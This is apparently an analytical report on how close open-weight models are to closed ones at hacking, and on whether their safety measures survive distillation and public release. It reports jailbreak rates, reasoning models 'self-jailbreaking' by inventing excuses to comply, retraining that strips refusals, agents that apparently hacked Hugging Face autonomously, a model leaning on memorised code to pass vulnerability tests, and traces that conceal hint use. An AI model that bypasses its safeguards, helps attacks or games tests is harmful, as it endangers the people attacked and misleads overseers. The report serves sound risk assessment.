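The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) or attacking websites. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, and eight need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months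 older.

The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack. AISI's experts built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so its overall result matched that of Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

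AISI concludes that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. But on the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so its lag there was more than seven months. The evidence that the gap has narrowed therefore comes mostly from GLM-5.2 and the narrow tasks.

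The simulated network is also much easier to attack than a well-run real one. The attacker starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The results are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but the measured lag between open and closed models is less affected because the closed models had the same advantages. AISI did little to adapt its set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

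The open models were cheaper to use:

| Work | Closed model | Cost | Open model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token network attack | Opus 4.6 | $85 | GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| One 100-million-token network attack | Opus 4.5 | $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models on other companies' services. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they are weak evidence about the hardest ones. For the price of one attempt by Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The extra attempts would help a lot if success were mostly luck, but they wouldn't help a model that always gets stuck at the same step.

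### Why estimates of the cyber lag differ

Several other groups have estimated the lag. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. *Import AI 452*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, summarises a study in which the best models had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human expert 3.2 hours. By this measure, GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to estimate the lag for GLM-5.3.

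| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| *Import AI 452* | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

GLM-5.3, the newest and strongest of these models, has one of the longest lags. One likely reason is that closed models improved very suddenly. AISI counts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it has recorded, so an open model could improve a great deal over the summer and still be further behind.

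A sudden jump in ability also makes the estimated lag depend more on which model it is counted from. Suppose that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in late August, was better than Opus 4.6, from early February, but not as good as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The lag would be almost seven months counted from Opus 4.6 and less than five counted from Mythos Preview. The estimate also depends on the tests used, since AISI's own results for GLM-5.2 differ by almost three months. The figures fit a typical lag of about half a year, slightly longer than most estimates for general ability, but they are too few to show a trend.

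### Later tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, shortly before Moonshot released its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models, which they tested with their outer safeguards switched off:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
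| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | – |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run code of the attacker's choice (out of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven. With only one success, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert the owner. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone has given it a way in. That conclusion seems fair as long as it isn't extended to better-defended systems.

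Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible, because a closed model that refuses to write exploits gives a student model no exploits to imitate. But Moonshot may not have trained Kimi K3 for this work, whereas Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 for it.

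Irregular's tests show similar progress. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model had solved any scenario in its CyScenarioBench, which requires models to plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve one, but it solved nothing in the harder FrontierCyber suite, which requires new research on real software. In October, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

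Irregular also found a reason to distrust some tests of how well models find vulnerabilities. Its researchers planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model made some use of code reconstructed from memory. A model that can recall the original version can spot what the testers changed. An attacker looking for an undiscovered flaw usually has no clean version to compare the code with, so a high score on such a test may exaggerate the threat.

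### The Firefox experiment

Browser developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, anyone who reads the fix can try to work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from public fixes without expert help. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker and gave the model only information that was public when each tested version of Firefox came out. The model had up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

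GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The visitor didn't have to click on anything or download a file.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Spread over six versions, that is about $17,000 each. A real attacker would probably need only some of this preparation and would pay for it once.

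The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished vulnerability. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the 27 October release. Similar attacks should now be harder, so the six-out-of-six result may not hold for later versions. The same approach failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch spent around $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues warn that it might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger model, and note that Moonshot's early figures suggest Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

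Closed models could already do something similar. In Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. This success rate isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's, because Anthropic counted success for each fix, whereas GLM-5.3 needed only one usable fix per version in Epoch's test. Anthropic also required exploits to run code, while Epoch's only had to read a file.

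### What does a release add to the tools attackers already have?

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with closed models, existing hacking tools and their own skill. By this test, anyone claiming that a release adds risk has to show both that the model can help with an attack and that the attacker would otherwise have failed, paid more or run a greater risk of getting caught.

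How much easier a large model such as GLM-5.3 makes cyberattacks depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that already employs exploit writers gains mainly speed. A criminal group without them gains more, because it lacks the reverse-engineering expertise whose scarcity, according to Anthropic, used to be the main obstacle to turning fixes into exploits. The Firefox experiment suggests that $1,000 of computing can now replace a good deal of that expertise, at least for the technical work.

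Closed models are less useful to an attacker than open-weight ones because they often refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. Other closed models are easier to misuse. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of prompts that got round the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. A provider can block such a prompt once it learns of it, so an attacker who relies on a closed model may lose access partway through an attack.

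Attackers may not need to download the weights to avoid refusals. Epoch ran GLM-5.3 through paid services, including Z.ai's own, and none refused or blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but nothing else distinguished them from real attackers. Some of the added risk therefore comes from services that don't screen requests but could start. The weights would then matter more, because an attacker could run the model on rented or private machines, where no AI provider checks requests.

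AISI, CAISI and Irregular tested much larger models than those that run on a laptop, so the hacking ability of laptop models has to be inferred. In the Qwen example, a model that fits on a single graphics card reached the ability of a closed model after about ten months. If hacking ability followed the same schedule, the best small models of December 2026 would be about level with Opus 4.6, and so with GLM-5.2. That estimate is probably too high, because hacking ability seems to reach open weights a little more slowly than general ability, and long attacks need a lot of memory for context.

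A laptop model is therefore more likely to help with parts of an attack, such as writing a script or explaining code, than to carry out the whole attack. Many attackers can already get that help from larger open models, so a laptop model adds little ability. It mainly adds secrecy, because it works offline and leaves no account, payment record or log with a provider. This secrecy matters most to people who would otherwise be afraid of getting caught, and it will matter more as small models improve.

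In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a reason to worry about models that can't complete an attack alone. He argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so an agent that helps with many tasks could change it greatly. He imagines criminals supervising teams of hacking agents and occasionally stepping in. A person could then help GLM-5.2 past the step where it stalled in AISI's test, which gave the models no human help. This is a reasonable prediction of what criminals could do, but it isn't evidence that they are doing it.

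### Evidence of real misuse

Criminals are using AI agents. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an agent that takes over other people's exposed AI models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that criminals want AI they don't have to pay for, but weak evidence about open weights, because the case does not establish that the hijacked models were open-weight. It also shows that attackers can steal access to models. A marginal-risk estimate should count this, since a stolen connection to a closed model costs the thief nothing.

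Two of the best-known cases of AI-assisted hacking, an extortion campaign and an espionage operation that Anthropic made public in 2025, involved Claude, a closed model. Anthropic could see what those attackers asked Claude to do, but nobody could write the same report about someone running GLM-5.3 on a private server. Investigators who recover malicious code usually can't tell which model wrote it, if any did. The two Claude cases therefore don't show that criminals prefer closed models, and a lack of reported cases involving open-weight models would be only weak evidence that they aren't being misused.

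An indirect approach is to look for an increase in damage after a capable model comes out. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that some people had predicted one. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the open model that reached Mythos's level, though Epoch's estimate of the lag leaves some doubt. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and wrote that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine".

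In October there was a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October", and a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert still largely defends his view, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. These events don't settle the argument, because the number of disclosed vulnerabilities also rises when defenders look harder, so a surge can be a sign of progress. Lambert also cites no evidence that GLM-5.3 was involved in the Binance theft, and closed models were improving during the same months.

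Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one part of a crime. Someone using the Firefox attack would have to set up the malicious site and get people who still had the vulnerable version to visit it. This limits how quickly new ability turns into damage, but probably only modestly for criminals who already run fraudulent websites.

There is good evidence that open-weight models can help attackers, but only poor evidence of how much harm they have added. The evidence on harm would improve if there were a large rise in successful attacks on ordinary organisations and it was linked to privately run models, or if losses stayed near their previous trend for a year in which models at least as capable as GLM-5.3 were freely available.

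### The case for giving defenders the same tools

Releasing a model openly can also help defenders, a benefit that critics of open models discuss less often than marginal risk. Large software companies can get help from closed developers through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but smaller organisations often can't. The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that advanced defensive tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source maintainers. Open weights also let a hospital or a bank examine its own systems without sending sensitive code to an outside company.

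In July 2026, OpenAI models acting autonomously tried to hack into Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence and, according to The Decoder, fended off the attack with considerable effort. A defender's requests can look much like an attacker's, so a model that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack is useful in such an emergency. But Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open models, and it might have fended off the attack without GLM-5.2.

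Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry should not release models with dangerous capabilities as open weights. He says hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

The two men seem to have different defenders in mind. Delangue is right about a company that runs one large online service, where engineers can apply a new defence once and protect every user. Papadatos is right about organisations with old equipment, few security staff and systems they can't easily switch off for an update. So an open release is likely to favour defenders in some places and attackers in others, and averaging the two would hide people who are badly exposed.

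Browsers are among the programs where defenders have better prospects. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI gives defenders a chance to win "decisively". (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the developer has a fix.) Until now, Mozilla says, companies could only hope to make exploits too expensive for most attackers to afford. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a developer who finds and fixes them faster than new ones appear should eventually have few serious ones left.

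Epoch's experiment complicates this, because every published fix also gives attackers a clue, and during the patch gap the price of an exploit fell to about $1,000. But the experiment led Mozilla to fix a vulnerability it had not known about. Ament and colleagues sensibly make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall, since they tested only one kind of attack on two of the best-maintained programs in the world.

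### The lag as preparation time

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders with access to it can look for weaknesses before a similar open model makes that ability available to everyone. Anthropic planned for this by restricting Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, said that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

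From the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights took a little under five months. Most organisations had much less time than that, because they had to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws:

time to spare = lag − time to find and fix − time to install

Suppose the lag is five months, a software company takes two months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital takes four months to install the update. The hospital is then protected after six months, so attackers with the open model have a month to use the flaw. If the hospital could install updates in two months, it would finish a month early. Faster installation helps such an organisation as much as a longer lag would, and the organisation can control only its installation time.

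The patch gap can make the final stage more dangerous than calculated. Once a fix is public, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to build an exploit. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, to move them from test versions to the public version faster, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws.

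Defenders also can't count on the next warning period being as long as the last. AISI cautions that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the jumps of April 2026, and each new closed model starts another warning period. Even if a single repair campaign finds 10,000 vulnerabilities, it protects people only if they receive the updates and the search continues with each stronger model.

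## Do safeguards survive distillation and release?

Most safeguards do not survive release, and distillation often weakens the rest. A downloaded copy runs without the provider's screening, monitoring or account bans, so its only safeguards are the behavior it learned in training and the knowledge left out of that training. Developers can cheaply repair much of the damage from distillation, but nobody has shown how to stop a determined user from undoing the repair.

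### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

| Safeguard | Does a downloaded copy keep it? |
|---|---|
| Refusals that the model learned in training | Yes, but the user can change the weights |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of the training data | Yes, but the user can supply the knowledge |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Only if the new operator installs some |
| Monitoring by the developer, account bans | No |

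DeepSeek's tests of R1 show how much the outer layer can matter. Its online service checks each message against a list of keywords, then has V3 read any flagged conversation and decide whether to retract the answer. DeepSeek asked R1 1,120 questions on sensitive subjects with and without this system. It then repeated the test using jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. These are the shares of unsafe answers:

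| Model | Direct questions (%) | With jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with the screening system | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |

With screening, R1 was about as safe as a leading closed model, though partly because the system rejected 87% of the jailbreak prompts outright. The downloadable version of R1 doesn't include this screening, so the results in the second row apply to it.

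DeepSeek advises anyone who offers R1 to the public to build similar screening. They can also use ready-made classifiers such as Mistral's open-weight Shieldstral, which according to The Next Web checks text and images against rules written in plain language. These tools are useful to a business that worries about what its customers might do, but a person who runs a model privately to misuse it has no reason to install one.

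### Why reasoning training weakens refusals

Distillation passes a teacher model's refusals to a student only through text in which the teacher refuses. About three quarters of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, where the right response is always to help. The training loss doesn't penalise a student for losing the ability to refuse.

The order of R1's training made this worse, because DeepSeek collected the samples before it trained R1 with rewards for harmlessness. All the students except the largest also started from models without a chat model's safety training, so they refused few requests even before distillation.

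Forgetting is only part of the explanation. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested many open-weight reasoning models, including models distilled from R1, on 313 harmful requests. Their baseline models gave harmful answers to under 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95%. Yet the reasoning models correctly labeled the same requests as safe or unsafe at least 95% of the time.

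The traces show how a model can recognise a harmful request and still help. Asked for a plan to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in 20 to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model.

To test whether such sentences cause the harmful answers, they looked inside a 7-billion-parameter model called s1.1-7B. They identified one pattern of internal activity that accompanies compliance and another that accompanies judging a request harmful. They then measured how each changed after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and after a replacement sentence without the excuse:

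| Sentence in the trace | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

When the researchers strengthened the second pattern after an excuse, the model refused more often, which is good evidence that the excuses matter in that model. Self-jailbreaking still leaves many of the harmful answers unexplained. The researchers also limited reasoning to 500 tokens, far fewer than these models often write, so the rates in ordinary use may be different.

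### How R1's students compare with ordinary chat models

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-parameter student with the Llama model it came from. These are the shares of safe responses:

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | R1's 70B student (%) | o3-mini, closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench (breaches of laws and company policies) | 52.9 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
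| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 70.4 | 43.2 | 95.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student did worse on all four tests, but the differences are not equally convincing. The drop on the code tool is large, and the seven-point drop on AIR-Bench is unlikely to be chance because that benchmark has 5,694 prompts. The five-point gap on the cyberattack test could be chance, since it has only 377 prompts. On phishing, Llama 3.3 was already so unsafe that the student could hardly do much worse.

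The student was slightly harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.3. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the student and 82% of the time against Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues saw cases where a reasoning model's chain of thought identified a danger and its answer was fairly safe. They also found R1 harder to jailbreak than V3, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The two groups used different jailbreaks, so neither ranking is likely to hold for attacks in general.

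When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers, the reasoning model's answers tended to be more detailed and so more useful to a wrongdoer. The reasoning traces were also less safe than the final answers. R1 sometimes worked through a harmful method in its trace, then identified the problem and refused to help, which offers little protection when the user can read the trace.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, looked at a wider range of behaviour in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a set of harmful prompts, the average safety score fell from 80% for ordinary chat models to 20% for distilled ones. Other results were mixed:

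| Measure | Chat models (%) | Distilled models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Toxicity on neutral prompts | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Personal data leaked when prompts encouraged it | 96.5 | 49.7 |

The distilled models became more willing to help with harmful requests and much more likely to refuse to answer harmless moral questions, but they also became better at protecting personal data. Their safety therefore did not decline in every respect.

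Kini and colleagues may overstate the effect of distillation. They compare DeepSeek's smallest student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, but DeepSeek built that student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of the difference could come from chat training that the student never had. Zhou and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem and shows a smaller decline.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The models distilled from R1 are old, and developers of later models have put more work into refusals. CAISI tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and the results depended heavily on how it phrased the request.

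CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 refused none of them and kept working for up to 300 turns.

The ExploitBench tasks don't mention a victim, and an attacker can just as easily leave out the malicious purpose. That probably explains why GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks either.

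On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models with their providers' classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 with no added safeguards. This fairly compares what a user can get from each model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. SaferAI's biology tasks drew no refusals.

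CAISI calls its results a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts in its tests. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model not to refuse. A low rate of harmful answers in such a test therefore shows how the model responds to people who use it as released, including careless or impulsive ones, but not what a capable attacker could get from it.

Safeguards also protect the model's own user. An agent that reads e-mail or web pages may meet hidden instructions from an attacker, and CAISI found that none of 31 public attacks of this kind took control of GLM-5.2. Release does not threaten this protection in the same way, because users have good reason to keep it. Distillation might weaken it, since Zhou and colleagues found that hidden or conflicting instructions succeeded against R1's 70-billion-parameter student 39% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama 3.3.

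### Can a student inherit traits from unrelated data?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's bad habits even after developers remove every bad example from the teacher's text. They told a teacher to love cats, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student began to name cats as its favourite animal. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning, and found it only when teacher and student came from the same base model.

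Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists and several animals. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ of each layer alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

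The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B was trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. It then mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under its usual Qwen prompt. The effect can evidently be very strong, but small changes to the setup can remove it.

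R1's students do not meet the shared-base condition, because R1 comes from V3 and the students come from Qwen and Llama, so subliminal learning probably does not explain their weak refusals. Developers do meet the condition when they train a model on the output of another version of the same model, as more of them did in 2026. The new results suggest that the risk is low if they train all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether LoRA explains those cases too.

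### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest way to restore safeguards in a distilled model is to add some refusals to its training data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its starting model, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about harmful requests to the original 1,000 science and mathematics problems. The new version refused over 95% of harmful requests and did about as well as before on reasoning tests. In about 37% of the traces that ended safely, it still made excuses for complying but no longer acted on them.

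Fifty examples cost almost nothing, so a developer has little excuse for leaving them out. It's less clear how many a larger project needs. If the proportion matters more than the count, a training set the size of DeepSeek's would need nearly 40,000.

The kind of safety example used in training also matters. According to *Safety for Whom?* (2026), short stock refusals can restore a model's willingness to refuse but may considerably reduce its reasoning ability. Other methods use longer explanations from a stronger model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that reasoning ability also fell when the examples came from a different model family. It tested this by training a small Qwen3 model and an R1 student of similar size on safety examples written by each other.

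*ThinkSafe* instead has the model write its own training examples, with an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. This cut Qwen3-8B's average score on the paper's safety tests from 19.6% to 4.5% (lower is better). Filtering the model's own answers without the added instruction gave an average of 21.3%, so the model evidently needed the instruction to produce refusals worth training on.

Even a student trained on a teacher's safety reasoning tends to remain less safe than the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found this gap across various teachers and students, and a more capable teacher did not reliably shrink it. Some unsafe answers seemed to come from habits of the student's base model. Generating several answers and discarding those that resemble the base model's behaviour helped, but this is another safeguard that works only if the person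 running the model chooses to use it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the pre-training data is attractive for open-weight models because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

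Their filter first looks for documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which catches about 8% of them. The stricter version discards all of these. A less strict version passes some of them to a small classifier, which keeps harmless biology documents. The filtering took under 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models still lacked most of the removed knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the filtered-out material.

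But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so a small team that starts from someone else's finished model can't use it. And a student model with a filtered base could learn the missing knowledge from an unfiltered teacher.

Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology, because a coding model doesn't need virology but does need to know how programs fail. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills.

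However, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, which had already completed a simulated network attack. Removing data from the later training could avoid adding to that ability but would not erase it. Without a version trained on the removed data, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the filtering achieved.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to make it hard to recover. In circuit breaking, for example, they train the model so that text on a forbidden subject scrambles its internal activity, while text on other subjects leaves it normal. O'Brien and colleagues report that further training can consistently undo existing methods of this sort within several hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. They left out one well-known method because it was expensive and, in earlier tests, had made models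 less fluent and had not resisted retraining well.

Circuit breaking complemented filtering by making the model worse at using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. But none of the tested defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents.

The record of 10,000 steps also offers limited reassurance, because that test used 300 million tokens, about 7% of the tokens in one pass over the data DeepSeek used to train each of its R1 students. A group that can afford to distill a reasoning model could keep training well past the point where the test stopped.

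## What can safety researchers do with open distilled models that they could not do otherwise?

Safety researchers can read and alter an open-weight model's internal workings, retrain it however they like, and keep a copy that never changes. Providers of closed models rarely allow any of this. Small distilled models also let a group with one rented processor do this work. The main weakness is that distilled models learned to reason by imitation, so findings about them may not hold for models that learned by reinforcement learning, or for the largest systems.

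### What weights allow and a service does not

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. Researchers with closed models did little except prompt them and study the replies. Of the papers that needed weights, 67% fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. Others compressed or merged models. Miller and colleagues chose these papers because they needed weights, so the percentages don't show how often research requires them.

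Some closed providers sell fine-tuning but disclose little about how it works. Nief and colleagues ran into this problem with OpenAI's models. With open weights, researchers can train a fault into a model and know exactly what caused it. They can then test whether a detector finds the fault or a treatment removes it.

Complete reasoning traces are also valuable. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as an answer that the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, a keyword search found that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A keyword search is a crude test of honesty, but the gap is large, and someone who saw only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

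Open weights also let researchers repeat experiments. When a provider retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can rerun earlier work on it. A researcher who downloads a model distilled from R1 can still run that same model in ten years.

### Finding the sentences that steer a trace

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences in a reasoning trace that most influence the final answer. They used the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

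At each sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times with the sentence in place, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote something new there. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning, then calculated

importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

This is the same divergence that on-policy distillation uses. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

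In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. A hexadecimal digit normally takes four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model first worked towards 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it set out to convert the number to decimal. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

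Across the 20 traces, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than sentences that did calculations. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. The method could help people who check traces for misbehaviour, because it shows where in a trace the model's course of action is set. But ten mathematics problems are a narrow basis for conclusions about misbehaviour.

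Researchers could do this part of the study through a service if it showed full traces and let customers edit them, but the next part needed the weights. A model contains many attention heads, components that control how much it draws on each earlier piece of text. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrated on a few sentences, mostly ones containing planning or checking. Switching off 512 of these heads, out of 1,920 in the model, cut its accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. When they switched off 256 heads instead, the difference was only four points, well within the margin of error, so these heads are probably more important than others, but not dramatically.

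### Turning a reasoning habit up or down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, altered the reasoning of three R1 students while they were running. They collected traces from 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the sentences where a student did things like backtrack (abandon one approach for another) or express uncertainty. For each behaviour they calculated a direction in the model's internal activity:

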